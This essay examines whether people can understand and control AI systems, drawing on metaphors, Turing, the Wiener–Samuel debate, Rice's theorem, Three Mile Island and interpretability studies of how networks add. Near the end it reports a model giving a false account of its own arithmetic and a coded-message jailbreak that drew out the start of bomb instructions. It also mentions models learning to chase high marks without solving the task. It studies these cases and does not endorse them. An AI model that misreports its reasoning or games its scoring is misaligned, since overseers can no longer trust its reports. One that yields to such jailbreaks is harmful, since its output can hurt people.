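People compare AI with many things besides cars. Matthijs Maas collected 55 such comparisons in the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*. He sorted them by whether they concern what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, what they use it for, or what side effects it has. "Black box" falls under what AI is, "agent" under how it works, and "tool" under how people relate to it, along with "animal" and "slave". So people who call the same system a black box, an agent and a tool may not be contradicting one another.

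Maas thinks a metaphor cannot strictly be wrong, only more or less suitable for a purpose. An argument that uses the metaphor can still be bad, and metaphors can influence people who never examine the argument. The Institute for Law & AI review cites a 2011 study in which people read a description of crime as either a "beast" or a "virus". Those who read "beast" were more likely to recommend law-and-order policies, while those who read "virus" gave more weight to policies resembling public health measures. Most people in both groups still chose law and order.

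People who warn about AI also use striking comparisons. Critics object that these comparisons give the impression that someone has a specific, credible model of how future AI will behave, one detailed enough to explain why a system would do one thing and not another. The critics say nobody has such a model.

In a podcast interview, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra passed on a comparison between training an AI and raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee. The animal is charming when it is small, but however well you raise it, it could tear off your face as an adult. The example shows that a creature can seem friendly and still turn out dangerous. To show that this is *likely* with AI, someone would have to explain why training an AI is more like raising a chimpanzee than raising a golden retriever, which rarely mauls anyone.

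In the same interview, Cotra rejected a comparison between AI and Google Maps because people decided what Google Maps should do and wrote code to make it do that, and nobody produces today's AI systems that way. The critics accept her objection and want the chimpanzee comparison scrutinized in the same way, which seems fair. If Google Maps is predictable because of how people made it, then Cotra has found a critical difference. But a chimpanzee's temper comes from its ancestors' evolution in the wild, and AI systems have no such ancestry, so anyone who expects them to become dangerous has to name some other cause.

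Defenders of analogies reply that a comparison usually makes one point, and that people should judge it on that point alone. The comparison of AI to a chimpanzee, for example, is useful against the belief that treating an AI kindly is bound to make it kind. Other differences between AI and chimpanzees don't undermine that use, just as "time is money" doesn't fail because nobody can put an hour in the bank.

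LeCun's turbojet analogy also shows clearly that people can't repair a machine before it exists, but it isn't evidence that the repair will succeed.

Analogies are also hard to avoid. A writer may predict that AI systems will grow up in our society, absorb our ideas and become our companions. This prediction is persuasive largely because it implicitly compares AI systems to children. Making the comparison explicit at least lets other people challenge the assumption that the two are alike.

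Both sides can agree that a tested model supports a conclusion better than an analogy does. John Norton's *The Material Theory of Induction* makes a similar argument from the history of science. Through his telescope, Galileo saw points of light on the moon just ahead of the advancing sunlight, and he concluded that the moon has mountains, as the Earth does. According to Norton, the conclusion was justified because light casts shadows in the same way on the moon as on the Earth, and the comparison with the Earth was mainly a convenient way to describe this.

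Other analogies looked just as good but failed. Heat flows from hot places to cold ones like a fluid, so physicists wrongly inferred that it also could not be created or destroyed. Sound and water waves need a medium to travel through, so physicists supposed that light travels through an "ether", an idea that lost support after Einstein introduced relativity. Norton points out that a warning against weak analogies would hardly have helped these physicists, because the analogies looked strong until new facts came in.

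### Which past cases count?

Researchers without a good model can collect all the relevant past cases and count how often things went well, which is better than picking one comparison. Statisticians call the collection a reference class and the frequency a base rate. A reference class of animals that people have raised has to include retrievers as well as chimpanzees.

AI may belong to more than one class, and the history of each suggests a different outcome. People have learned to live with nearly all technologies, from electricity to jets, which is encouraging if we count AI as a technology. But we could also count it among more capable rivals, and that record is grim. Humans have driven many other species to extinction, often without meaning to, and peoples with weaker weapons have repeatedly lost their land to peoples with stronger ones.

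Probability theory has no rule for combining the record for technologies with the record for more capable rivals. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people's probability of staying in control is 0.99 for a technology and 0.1 for a more capable rival. For something that is both, the probability could be anywhere from 0 to 1 if such things make up only a tiny part of each class. We can't estimate it from history either, because no earlier technology was clearly a more capable rival as well.

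The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which there are reliable statistics. For AI, that might be machine-learning systems that carry out long tasks on their own, but these have existed for only a few years. They can provide evidence about ordinary faults, but not yet much about systems more capable than the people in charge of them.

People also disagree about whether AI belongs in a given class. Pinker would not class AI as a rival, because he thinks being smart does not give a machine anything to compete for. His opponents would say that calling AI a technology leaves open whether it will act against its users. Each side's choice of class therefore assumes part of its conclusion.

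A better approach is to ask why each class has its record. Technologies have done well largely because people could test and correct them, and asbestos did harm for so long partly because the harm was slow to appear. More capable rivals have usually been dangerous because they had aims of their own and the weaker side could not stop them. An AI system that people could reliably test and correct would share the feature that let people fix jets, even if it were highly intelligent. If it resisted correction, it would share a feature that makes rivals dangerous, even though people had built it.

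## Can people make things they cannot understand or control?

The argument from making depends on the premise that people understand and control what they make. People often defend this premise for computers by saying that a machine only does what someone told it to do. Ada Lovelace expressed this idea in 1843 when she wrote about the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that the English mathematician Charles Babbage had designed in the 1830s but never finished building. It would have taken its instructions from punched cards. In her long notes to her English translation of *Sketch of The Analytical Engine*, by the Italian engineer Menabrea, Lovelace wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and can do only what "we know how to order it to perform".

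Lovelace wanted to guard readers against exaggerated ideas of the engine's powers. Her remark was about people setting what the machine does, not about foreseeing it. In an earlier note, she pointed out that the engine could solve a formula nobody had worked out before, as long as someone knew the series of operations. She thought this might turn out to be the engine's greatest value. Astronomers had published rival calculations of about 295 numbers that describe disturbances in the moon's motion, and they agreed exactly on only 101. The engine would remove the arithmetical mistakes, but its users would still have to wait for the answer, even though they had set every step.

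Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped found computer science, took up her remark in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. Turing (1950) considered the claim that a machine can never take us by surprise and replied that machines often surprised him, mostly because he had calculated in a hurry. His point was that people tend to assume, wrongly, that anyone who knows a fact also knows everything that follows from it. Grandmasters, for example, are still working out what follows from the rules of chess, which a child can learn in an afternoon.

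Turing also described a small program he had set up on a computer in Manchester. Given a sixteen-figure number, it replied with another number within two seconds. He defied anyone to predict, from studying its replies, how it would reply to a number nobody had tried. Someone who could read the program could have worked out any reply by following the instructions, but an observer who saw only its behaviour had little basis for a prediction. Anyone who judges a machine only by testing it is in the same position as that observer.

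Turing's other reply to Lovelace was about machines that learn. He suggested writing a program that resembles a child's mind, which would be simpler than imitating an adult's, and then teaching it, partly through rewards and punishments. The teacher would often be "very largely ignorant" of what was going on inside the machine, but might still be able to predict its behaviour to some extent. Turing thought that learning machines made Lovelace's claim seem strange.

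Alan Turing admitted that the idea of a learning machine might seem paradoxical to some readers, because a machine's rules of operation are supposed to be fixed. He answered that the fixed rules stay the same while lesser, temporary rules change, and he compared the fixed rules to the Constitution of the United States. The Constitution determines how Congress passes laws but not which laws it passes. Similarly, a programmer can write every line of a learning program without knowing which rules it will end up following.

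Turing distinguished errors of functioning from errors of conclusion. In an error of functioning, a mechanical or electrical fault makes a machine behave differently from how its designers intended. In an error of conclusion, the machine works as designed but produces a false statement. The airliner valve that stuck in the cold was an error of functioning, and engineers could find the part responsible. A machine that generalises from examples will sometimes generalise wrongly, as Turing expected, without having a broken part for an engineer to find.

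### Wiener and Samuel

By 1960 these questions had become practical. According to Hong (2004), in *Man and Machine in the 1960s*, American manufacturers were using seven general-purpose digital computers in 1951 and 7,500 in 1961. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) wanted readers to reject entirely a belief he attributed to the man in the street, that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it, and so a machine that people made must always remain open to their interference.

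Wiener's main example was a program that played checkers, or draughts. Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, had written the best-known one. No program could examine every possible game, because Samuel calculated in 1959 that this would take about 10²¹ centuries even at three billion moves a second. His program looked at least three moves ahead, and sometimes as many as twenty, and gave each position it reached a score:

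score = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + w₃f₃ + …

Each *f* is a feature of the position, such as how many more pieces the program has than its opponent, and each *w* is a weight that determines how much the feature counts. The program chose the move that led to the best score it could get if the opponent always made the most damaging reply. In its learning mode, it adjusted the weights based on its games. Samuel gave it the rules, a sense of direction and an incomplete list of features that he thought might matter, but did not tell it how much each one mattered. After eight or ten hours of play, the program could beat Samuel, so he can't have given it the winning strategy, because he did not have it himself.

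Wiener concluded that such machines escape the "completely effective control" of their makers. He granted that people may eventually be able to understand any machine they build, but argued that they may do so too late. A driver who reacts too slowly hits the wall even though the brakes work. Wiener compared this with locomotor ataxia, in which a patient with sound muscles can't stand up because he gets no information about the position of his limbs. Similarly, someone with a working off switch may not know when to use it.

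This can happen even when the machine is slow. Wiener wrote that if a bottle factory runs on a program that maximises production, the owner may go bankrupt before he learns he should have stopped six months earlier. When people can't intervene in time, they have to be quite sure that the purpose they put into the machine is the one they really want. *Toward Ethical AIED (2022)* points out that the computer scientist Stuart Russell has returned to these observations in his criticism of AI research.

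Wiener's most alarming example was a machine trained to fight a nuclear war. It would have to learn from war games, because humanity would probably be gone before there had been enough real nuclear wars to train it. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points at the cost of national survival. In today's terms, he was describing a badly chosen objective and a distribution shift.

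Wiener was less convincing when he compared intelligent machines with slaves. He wrote that owners want a slave to be both intelligent and subservient, and that nobody can be completely both. A clever Greek slave in Rome must often have directed his duller master. But the slave had interests of his own before anyone enslaved him, and Pinker would reply that intelligence does not give a machine any. Wiener's argument about timing does not depend on the machine having interests, because the bottle factory can ruin its owner without them.

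Samuel answered in *Science* in September 1960. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces the core of his reply, which is that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that any "intentions" it seems to have are either the programmer's own or derived from them by rules the programmer specified. Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer* also quotes his claim that "Wiener to the contrary, nothing comes out which has not been put in".

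Samuel was right that his program's goal came from him, since he had decided that having more pieces than the opponent counts as good. He noted that if he had reversed the sign of that term, the program would have played "give-away" checkers, trying to lose its pieces, and learning would only have made it better at losing them. Wiener was right that the weights and the moves were not Samuel's. Both claims fit Turing's comparison with a constitution, because Samuel wrote the constitution and the program's experience produced the laws.

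The two men disagreed mainly over whether the fixed goal is enough to keep people safe. Samuel conceded a good deal on this point when he referred to derived intentions, because a programmer can hate a derived intention. Wiener had mentioned genies himself, along with a story in which a father wishes for £200 on a magic monkey's paw and receives it as compensation for his son's death. He meant that computers carry out requests literally, as the magic does in such stories, not that computers are magic.

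Samuel was also confident partly because of how he had designed his program. In his 1959 paper he described two approaches to machine learning. One starts with a randomly connected network and shapes its behaviour through reward and punishment, which might lead to general-purpose learning machines. The other uses a highly organised program that can learn only certain specific things. He chose the second because it was far more efficient at the time. This choice also let a person look at a weight in his program and know which feature of the board it applied to. Today's language models descend from the first approach, and nobody can read their weights that way.

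Samuel's checkers program became famous in 1962 by beating Robert Nealey, whom IBM presented as a former Connecticut champion and one of the country's best players. But Nealey did not win the state title until 1966, and he lost the game through an elementary blunder, according to an account by Jonathan Schaeffer, who later wrote a much stronger checkers program. The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* reproduces the account. Nealey won the rematch with one win and five draws. In 1966 the program lost all eight games it played against the two contenders for the world championship. The public had greatly overestimated the program, but Wiener's argument only required one that could outplay its author.

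In 1962 Samuel published an article, also called *Artificial Intelligence*, that describes AI as "neither a myth nor a threat to man". After Wiener's death, Samuel (1981) drafted comments on a 1952 essay in which Wiener was still fairly relaxed about automation. He praised the essay but complained that Wiener later developed an "almost paranoid obsession" with the subject. Samuel endorsed Wiener's earlier view that the dangers of machines come from human stupidity and shortcomings, not from any independent will.

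The older Wiener might not have objected much. In *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interview with U.S. News & World Report, he said there was a danger of computers getting the upper hand, and that the danger was "essentially intellectual laziness". Both he and Samuel expected trouble to start with people. Samuel found this reassuring, but it is reassuring only to someone who thinks people can be relied on not to be lazy or stupid.

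### What no procedure can decide

In 1953 the American mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that no general procedure can take any program and always correctly answer a question about what it will do, such as whether it will ever print the word "launch". If people can't keep up with a machine while it runs, they can't rely on such a procedure to check it beforehand.

The proof builds on Turing's 1936 result that no checker can correctly tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run for ever. Suppose someone had such a checker. She could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of the answer. The checker would be wrong either way, because the program would run for ever if the answer were "stops" and stop if the answer were "runs for ever".

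Suppose a checker could tell whether any given program will ever print "launch". For any program P that prints nothing, we can write a second program that runs P and then prints "launch". The second program prints the word exactly when P stops, so the checker could be used to find out whether P stops. Turing had shown that nothing can do this for every program. By Rice's theorem, the same argument works for any question about what a program computes, provided that the answer is yes for some programs and no for others.

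Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues used this mathematics to argue in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021) that no procedure can decide in every case whether a superintelligent program would harm people. The proof is sound, but it shows only a limited amount about control. The theorem applies to all software, including the software in airplanes, so it can't explain why AI would be harder to control than an airplane. It also covers only procedures that must answer yes or no for every possible program. An inspector who approves only the programs she can prove harmless will reject some harmless ones but never approve a harmful one. Switching off a computer also doesn't require predicting what its program will do.

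Rice's theorem still allows people to prove things about a particular program, especially one they have written with the proof in mind. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues in Australia reported such a proof for seL4, the kernel of an operating system. A kernel is the central program that controls which other programs may use the computer's memory and processor. seL4 has about 8,700 lines of the programming language C and 600 lines of lower-level code. The team wrote a precise specification of how the kernel must behave and then proved, with a computer checking every step, that the C code always follows it.

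Testing and early use had exposed 16 defects in the kernel's code, and the work on the proof exposed another 144. The proof and the tools for it took about 20 person-years, for a program that would fit in a book. The proof assumed that the hardware, the lower-level code and the compiler, which translates C into machine instructions, were all correct. It also covered only the requirements in the specification, so if the specification had left out something that users care about, the kernel could have passed without it.

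People can therefore control software very tightly when they know what they want it to do and build it so that they can prove it does that. Samuel's view of machines describes seL4 almost perfectly. But developers who can't write a specification for their program can't begin such a proof.

### A market, a bee and a reactor

On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index was nearly 1,000 points, or about 9%, below the previous day's close. In a joint report that September, the two federal agencies that regulate securities and futures trading traced this "Flash Crash" to a day of nervous trading and one large sale. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on a share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program sold at a target rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading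 volume, regardless of price or time.

High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and then traded them back and forth among themselves. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their combined holdings. This raised the trading volume, and the fund's program, which set its pace by volume, sold faster as the price fell. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the futures exchange halted trading in the contract for five seconds. The price steadied and then started to rise.

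The disorder in individual shares lasted longer. More than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, took place at prices at least 60% away from those of moments before. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000, and the exchanges later cancelled those trades. People still argue about the causes. The operator of the futures exchange disputed the emphasis on the fund's sale, and a London trader, Navinder Singh Sarao, later pleaded guilty to fraud and to placing orders he intended to cancel, some of them on the day of the crash.

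According to the regulators, the fund's program did exactly what its instructions specified. Its users had set its behaviour, but nobody foresaw what it would do in a market full of other programs. Wiener's worry about speed was justified, since no human trader could have worked out what was happening in 14 seconds. The remedy was also automatic. Someone at the exchange had decided in advance what kind of price movement should trigger a pause, and the pause came in time. Regulators soon added similar pauses for individual shares. Supporters of the tool view can fairly claim the pause as a success for automatic brakes, but such a brake requires somebody to know beforehand which measurement will signal trouble.

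The honey bees that spread across the Americas after 1957 escaped human control much more slowly. European honey bees did poorly in the Brazilian tropics, so in 1956 the geneticist Warwick Kerr brought queens from southern and eastern Africa to the state of São Paulo, hoping to breed a more productive bee. He knew that African bees defend their nests fiercely. Screens on his hives kept the queens inside, but in 1957 someone removed the screens, and 26 colonies escaped with their queens. Their descendants interbred with the European bees already there.

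The entomologist Mark Winston reviewed what followed in the *Annual Review of Entomology* in 1992. The Africanized bees advanced roughly 300 to 500 kilometres a year through South and Central America. In the late 1980s the United States and Mexico tried to slow them by trapping and destroying swarms, but the first wild swarm reached Texas in October 1990. Kerr had foreseen the main danger and taken a sensible precaution, but once the bees were breeding in the wild, neither he nor the two governments thirty years later had any way to recall them.

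If domesticated animals are artefacts, as Sperber thinks, Kerr's bees count as a product that escaped its maker. They also show that permanently losing control of something need not be a catastrophe. The bees killed people and livestock, and many beekeepers gave up, but others learned to wear better protective clothing and keep hives away from houses. In 1996 the bee researcher David De Jong described Brazil's forty years with the bees as a story of adaptation and success. Software can't breed as bees do, but people can copy it, and a company that publishes a model's weights can't recall the copies.

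Unlike the crash and the spread of the bees, the reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania was a machine, and its designers understood the physics well. Early on 28 March 1979, the pumps that supplied water to its steam generators stopped. The reactor shut itself down within seconds, as it should have. Rising pressure in the cooling system had opened a relief valve, which then failed to close. A light in the control room went out, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed, but the light showed only that the valve had received an electrical signal to close.

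Cooling water drained out through the valve for more than two hours. Because of a reading on another instrument, the operators thought the system held too much water and cut back the emergency supply. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, which made it harder to notice that water was escaping. About half of the reactor's core melted. The building around the reactor stayed intact, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimates that the two million people nearby received an average radiation dose smaller than that from a chest X-ray.

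LeCun's reassurance about an AI in a data centre depends on people being able to switch it off. At Three Mile Island, the off switch worked and the nuclear chain reaction ended almost at once, but the radioactive material in the core kept giving off heat, and people still had to cool it. Shutting down a machine does not always stop the harm it can cause.

The sociologist Charles Perrow opened his book *Normal Accidents* (1984) with the accident at Three Mile Island. He argued that serious accidents are more or less inevitable in systems that combine interactive complexity with tight coupling. In an interactively complex system, parts affect one another in ways the designers did not plan and the operators can't easily see. In a tightly coupled system, each event quickly leads to the next, with little slack and few chances to pause. A university is complex but can tolerate delays, while a dam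 is tightly coupled but works in ways engineers can follow. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled. Perrow called its accidents "normal" because he thought they come from the nature of the system, even if they are rare.

Perrow did not think better management could remove the problem. Complex systems need operators who are free to investigate and improvise, while tightly coupled systems need everyone to carry out prescribed responses at once, and he thought no organisation could fully provide both. Adding safety devices, such as the relief valve at Three Mile Island, may not help either, because each one is another part that can interact with the others.

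The sociologist Andrew Hopkins has argued that Three Mile Island was not a normal accident in Perrow's sense, because an organisation that learned from its failures could have prevented it. A similar failure had occurred in September 1977 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where a relief valve of the same kind stuck open and the operators also cut back the emergency water. That reactor was running at low power, and the operators found the open valve after about 20 minutes. Engineers who studied the incident wrote warnings, but these never reached the operators in Pennsylvania. After 1979 American operators trained differently and shared reports of faults more widely, and no American power reactor has had a meltdown since.

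Hopkins seems to have the stronger argument about this accident, because the fault had appeared before and people had understood it. But his explanation depends on a mild earlier failure that gave someone the chance to learn, which is the fourth of the five conditions. Perrow's concepts are still useful even if you doubt that accidents are inevitable, because people can change how tightly a system is coupled. A language model is loosely coupled to the rest of the world when a person reads its answers before acting on them. The coupling is much tighter if the model can move money or alter a company's computers within seconds, but the owner can loosen it by requiring approval for each step.

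### Human action without human design

Defenders of the argument from making may still think that the crash and the bees are irrelevant. They could say that premise 2 was only about things that people design, and nobody set out to make a market crash.

The Scottish philosopher Adam Ferguson wrote in *An Essay on the History of Civil Society* (1767) that nations stumble upon institutions that are the result of human action but not of any human design. Two hundred years later, the economist Friedrich Hayek used Ferguson's phrase as the title of an essay. Hayek complained that since the ancient Greeks people had divided everything into the natural and the artificial, and so had no proper category for things like languages, markets and customs, which exist only because of what people do but which nobody planned.

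Hayek's simplest example is a footpath. The first person to cross rough country picks the easiest way she can find. Her steps make that way slightly easier for the next person, who is then more likely to use it. Over time a clear path forms, though each walker only wanted to get across. They all acted on purpose, but that doesn't mean any of them chose the route. The Flash Crash came about in a similar way, with trading programs in place of walkers.

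Hayek thought that markets often work better than anything a planner could devise, because they draw on knowledge that no single person has. He did not regard things as dangerous just because nobody designed them, and he thought people could still influence them. People may be able to predict the general pattern of a complex system without predicting its details. In his 1974 Nobel lecture, he advised them to cultivate such a system as a gardener cultivates plants, by providing the right conditions for growth. This gives people real influence over the system, but less than they have over something they build to a design.

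Hong quotes the microbiologist René Dubos, who was gloomier about the same gap. Dubos said that technology cannot escape human control in theory but in practice follows an essentially independent course. He was talking about technology as a whole, which fits Ferguson's description well because thousands of companies and laboratories each choose what to build next without anyone deciding where all of it should lead.

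Restricting premise 2 to designed things makes it more plausible but makes premise 1, that people make AI systems, doubtful. If "make" means designing something down to the rules it follows, it may not apply to AI systems, because nobody writes the rules that a trained network follows. The argument needs "make" to mean the same thing in both premises, and premise 2 is false if the word is used more loosely.

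AI systems don't fit neatly into Ferguson's category, either. A footpath has no owner, whereas a company trains a language model deliberately, chooses its data and objective, and can decide not to release it. The company therefore has far more influence over the model than any walker had over the path. Its position is closer to that of Kerr, who knew what sort of bee he wanted but had to wait to see what he got.

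### Using what we don't understand

Three Mile Island refutes the universal version of premise 2, even for machines that people designed in detail. People cannot always control what they make. But most bridges stand, most farm animals stay on their farms, and seL4 does what its specification requires, so the failures do not show that AI must be uncontrollable. They only remove one reason to be confident that people can control it, so they do not affect the argument from repair.

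Supporters of the tool view also reply that understanding matters less than critics suppose, because people safely use many things they don't understand. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but nobody could explain how it relieves pain until the British pharmacologist John Vane did so in 1971. Surgeons have operated under general anaesthesia since 1846, and many patients would have died without those operations, yet scientists still do not fully know how anaesthetics cause unconsciousness. Engineers built working steam engines for more than a century before physicists had a satisfactory theory of heat.

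The reply is a good one against anyone who argues that AI is unsafe simply because nobody can follow its inner workings. People can sometimes predict what something will do without knowing why it does it. Turing's teacher could predict her pupil to some extent while being largely ignorant of its insides, and an anaesthetist predicts her patient's response well enough to bring him round. People can also lose control of something that is well understood, as the operators of the reactor in Pennsylvania did even though its designers understood it.

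The anaesthetist relies on a long record of the same few drugs in people like her next patient, rather than on an explanation of how the drugs work. She monitors his breathing and heartbeat throughout and can reduce the dose at any time, and the drug acts the same way whether or not she is watching. Not understanding a drug is more dangerous when the record is limited. Doctors had given aspirin to children for about eighty years before researchers linked it to Reye's syndrome, a rare illness that can damage the brain and liver. Nobody knew enough about how aspirin works to predict the link, and too few children fell ill for doctors to notice it sooner.

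An AI developer could try to build a record like the anaesthetist's by keeping the same model in use for years, on similar tasks, supervised by people who can intervene. A company that replaces its model every few months and gives each new one harder tasks has to rebuild much of that record each time.

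## What do the makers of a machine-learning system control?

Developers who have no long record could still rely on knowing how their product works, as brake engineers do. When a driver presses the pedal, a rod pushes a small piston into a cylinder of fluid. The fluid carries the pressure through pipes to larger pistons at the wheels, which squeeze pads against a spinning disc. The pressure is the same throughout the fluid, so a piston with ten times the area pushes ten times as hard. Engineers decided what each part would do before anyone made it, so a mechanic who finds that the pedal sinks to the floor knows to look for a leak. Brakes also do things nobody planned, such as squeal, and engineers still struggle to predict whether a new design will do so, but they know which parts stop the car and why.

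The developers of a language model also make many deliberate choices, but nearly all of them are about the process that produces the model. The developers find out what the resulting model is like afterwards.

### From random numbers to a finished model

Developers start with an architecture, a plan that fixes how many layers of units the network has, how wide each layer is and how numbers pass between them. Language models usually use a variant of the transformer architecture. Its attention layers move information between positions in the text, and its other layers process the information at each position. A computer then sets the weights to random numbers. The architecture doesn't give any unit a particular function, and at this stage the network produces gibberish.

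The developers also choose the data. They decide which websites, books and computer programs to include, and write filters to remove duplicates, spam and material they consider dangerous. Nobody could read the trillions of words that remain, so developers know where the text came from much better than they know what it contains. They test the model to find out what it has learned from the text. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) points out that nobody designed the company's model Claude as a calculator, yet it can add numbers without writing out the steps.

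In the first and longest stage of training, the objective is to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Suppose the network gave probability *p* to the token that came next. Its penalty, which researchers call the loss, is

loss = −ln *p*

The loss is about 4.6 if the network gave the right token a probability *p* of 0.01, about 0.69 if *p* was 0.5, and zero if *p* was 1. Training lowers the average loss over all the text. The formula has no term for truth, politeness or correct arithmetic, so the model learns these only to the extent that they help it predict what people wrote.

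To lower the loss, the computer works out a slope for every weight, which measures how quickly the loss would rise if that weight grew slightly. It then moves the weight the other way. In the simplest version of the method,

new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope

With a weight of 0.300, a slope of 2 and a learning rate of 0.001, the new weight is 0.298. The computer adjusts billions of weights like this at once. Engineers choose the learning rate and watch the loss fall, but they do not consider whether 0.298 is a good value. Samuel decided what the weights in his checkers program were for, but nobody has decided that for this weight.

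After this stage, the model can continue almost any text but does not reliably answer questions, so developers train it further. In one common method, people compare pairs of answers, and a second network learns to predict which answer they would prefer. Developers then adjust the language model's weights so that it produces more answers that the second network scores highly. They also give the model tasks that a computer can mark, such as writing a program that passes certain tests. Developers choose the raters, the guidelines, the tasks and the scoring. They then have to test the model to find out whether it has learned to solve the problems or only to get high marks.

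Finally, developers write instructions that the model receives every time someone uses it, for instance to be brief or to avoid giving legal advice. They choose every word and can change the wording in a minute without any new training. The model treats these instructions as more text to respond to, whereas a computer carries out a line of code exactly as written. Training has made the model likely to follow the instructions, and developers again measure how likely, and in which situations.

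### How a small network learned to add

These steps leave a lot open, and a close study of one small network shows how much. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer with one layer of each kind to add numbers modulo 113. This works like a clock with 113 hours, where the total starts again from 0 when it reaches 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The network has a little over 200,000 weights. It received each number as a separate symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 5 comes after 4.

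There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums. The researchers trained the network on 30% of them and tested it on the rest. It soon got every training sum right but most of the test sums wrong, which means it had memorised the answers. The researchers kept training it, and after about 10,000 passes through the training sums, its accuracy on the test sums rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement "grokking".

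The network had learned a method that uses trigonometry. It places the numbers around a circle, each 14/113 of a full turn, or about 44.6 degrees, from the last. On this circle 100 lies at 140.2 degrees, 20 lies at 172.0 degrees, and 7 lies at 312.2 degrees, the sum of the other two angles. Adding the angles therefore gives the right answer, and the clock returns to zero automatically because a full turn ends where it began.

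The network does not store the angles themselves. It stores their cosines and sines, and it combines them according to an identity that many people learn at school:

cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b*

For 100 + 20, the two products are about 0.761 and 0.089, and their difference is 0.672, the cosine of 312.2 degrees. A matching identity gives the sine of the same angle. The network then uses both values to score every possible answer *c* by computing cos(*a* + *b* − *c*), which equals 1 when *c* is correct and is less than 1 otherwise.

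The network uses five circles because, on a single circle, some wrong answers score almost as well as the right one. On the circle just described, the wrong answer 15 scores 0.998. The five circles have steps of 14/113, 35/113, 41/113, 42/113 and 52/113 of a turn, and the network adds up their scores. If all five counted equally, the right answer would get 5 and the answer 15 would get about 1.4.

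Nobody wrote any of this into the network. Nanda and colleagues worked it out after training. They first noticed that the network's weights and internal activity rise and fall in regular waves as the input numbers increase. Using a Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into simple waves, they found that only a handful of frequencies mattered. They then checked whether the network combined these waves as the identity requires. For the first circle, the two products should have coefficients of equal size and opposite sign, and they measured 44.6 and −43.6.

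The researchers also tested the explanation by changing the network. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from its output made its predictions much worse, while deleting everything except the five reduced the loss by 70%. They replaced 433 of the 512 units in the middle of the network with formulas of the predicted kind, and its accuracy stayed the same. A plausible but wrong explanation would probably have failed these tests.

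The researchers did influence which method appeared. They used weight decay, a setting that shrinks all the weights slightly at each step, and without it or something similar their networks only memorised. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that other training settings in later work produced qualitatively different mechanisms for the same task. The trigonometric method was not a one-off, since *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same kind of identities in a diffusion model, a type of network that generates images, when it learned modular addition from pictures. Circles suit arithmetic that wraps around, so a mathematician might have guessed the method beforehand. But the researchers' settings affected the method only indirectly, and they had to analyse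 the finished network to find out which one it had learned.

Tests can also fail to show that a network is learning a new method. Once Nanda and colleagues knew the network's method, they went back through the training and found that it had been forming between about pass 1,400 and pass 9,400. The network's results on both the training sums and the test sums barely changed during that time. The researchers could measure the hidden progress because they already knew which frequencies to look for, and they admit that they had no general way to predict when the sudden improvement would come.

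### How much can researchers explain in a large model?

The small network offers some support for the tool view, because people eventually understood it in more detail than doctors understand anaesthetics. But Nanda and colleagues did much of the analysis by hand, for one task, and cautioned that larger models use more mechanisms, and larger ones, for much harder tasks.

Two years later, researchers at Anthropic studied addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model the company had released in October 2024 (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*). A single unit in such a model often contributes to many unrelated computations, so examining units individually explains little. The researchers therefore trained a substitute network that roughly reproduces the model's internal activity with 30 million "features", many of which respond to something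 a person can name, such as a number ending in 6. They traced how the features influence one another on a given input, then altered the corresponding activity in the real model to see whether its output changed as expected.

The model adds 36 and 59 by two routes at once. One produces a rough estimate of the answer, near 92. In the other, features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate a feature for "the sum ends in 5", much as a child recalls that 6 + 9 = 15. Together, the two routes give 95.

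When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens. Schools teach addition this way, but the researchers had observed a different process inside the model. They suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating people's explanations in its training text, and learned to do sums separately. The wrong explanation does no harm when the sum is correct, but it means that people can't find out how a model works just by asking it. An engineer who relied on the explanation would look for faults in a carrying step that doesn't exist.

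The addition features also turned up in unexpected places. The feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 was active when the model read a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal was founded, gives 1995, the year that volume appeared. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the model predicted 1998. Engineers don't expect a car's brakes to help run its radio, but a part of a trained network may take on any job that lowers the loss, so changing it to correct one fault may disturb something that seems unrelated.

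Interpretability can also help diagnose a fault. Anthropic's researchers studied a trick in which a coded message led Claude 3.5 Haiku to spell out the word "bomb" and start giving instructions for making one. They found that features promoting grammatical and consistent sentences kept the model going once it had begun, and that it refused only after finishing its sentence. This finding identifies a cause that someone could try to correct. But according to Anthropic, people needed a few hours to understand the mechanism behind a prompt of only tens of words.

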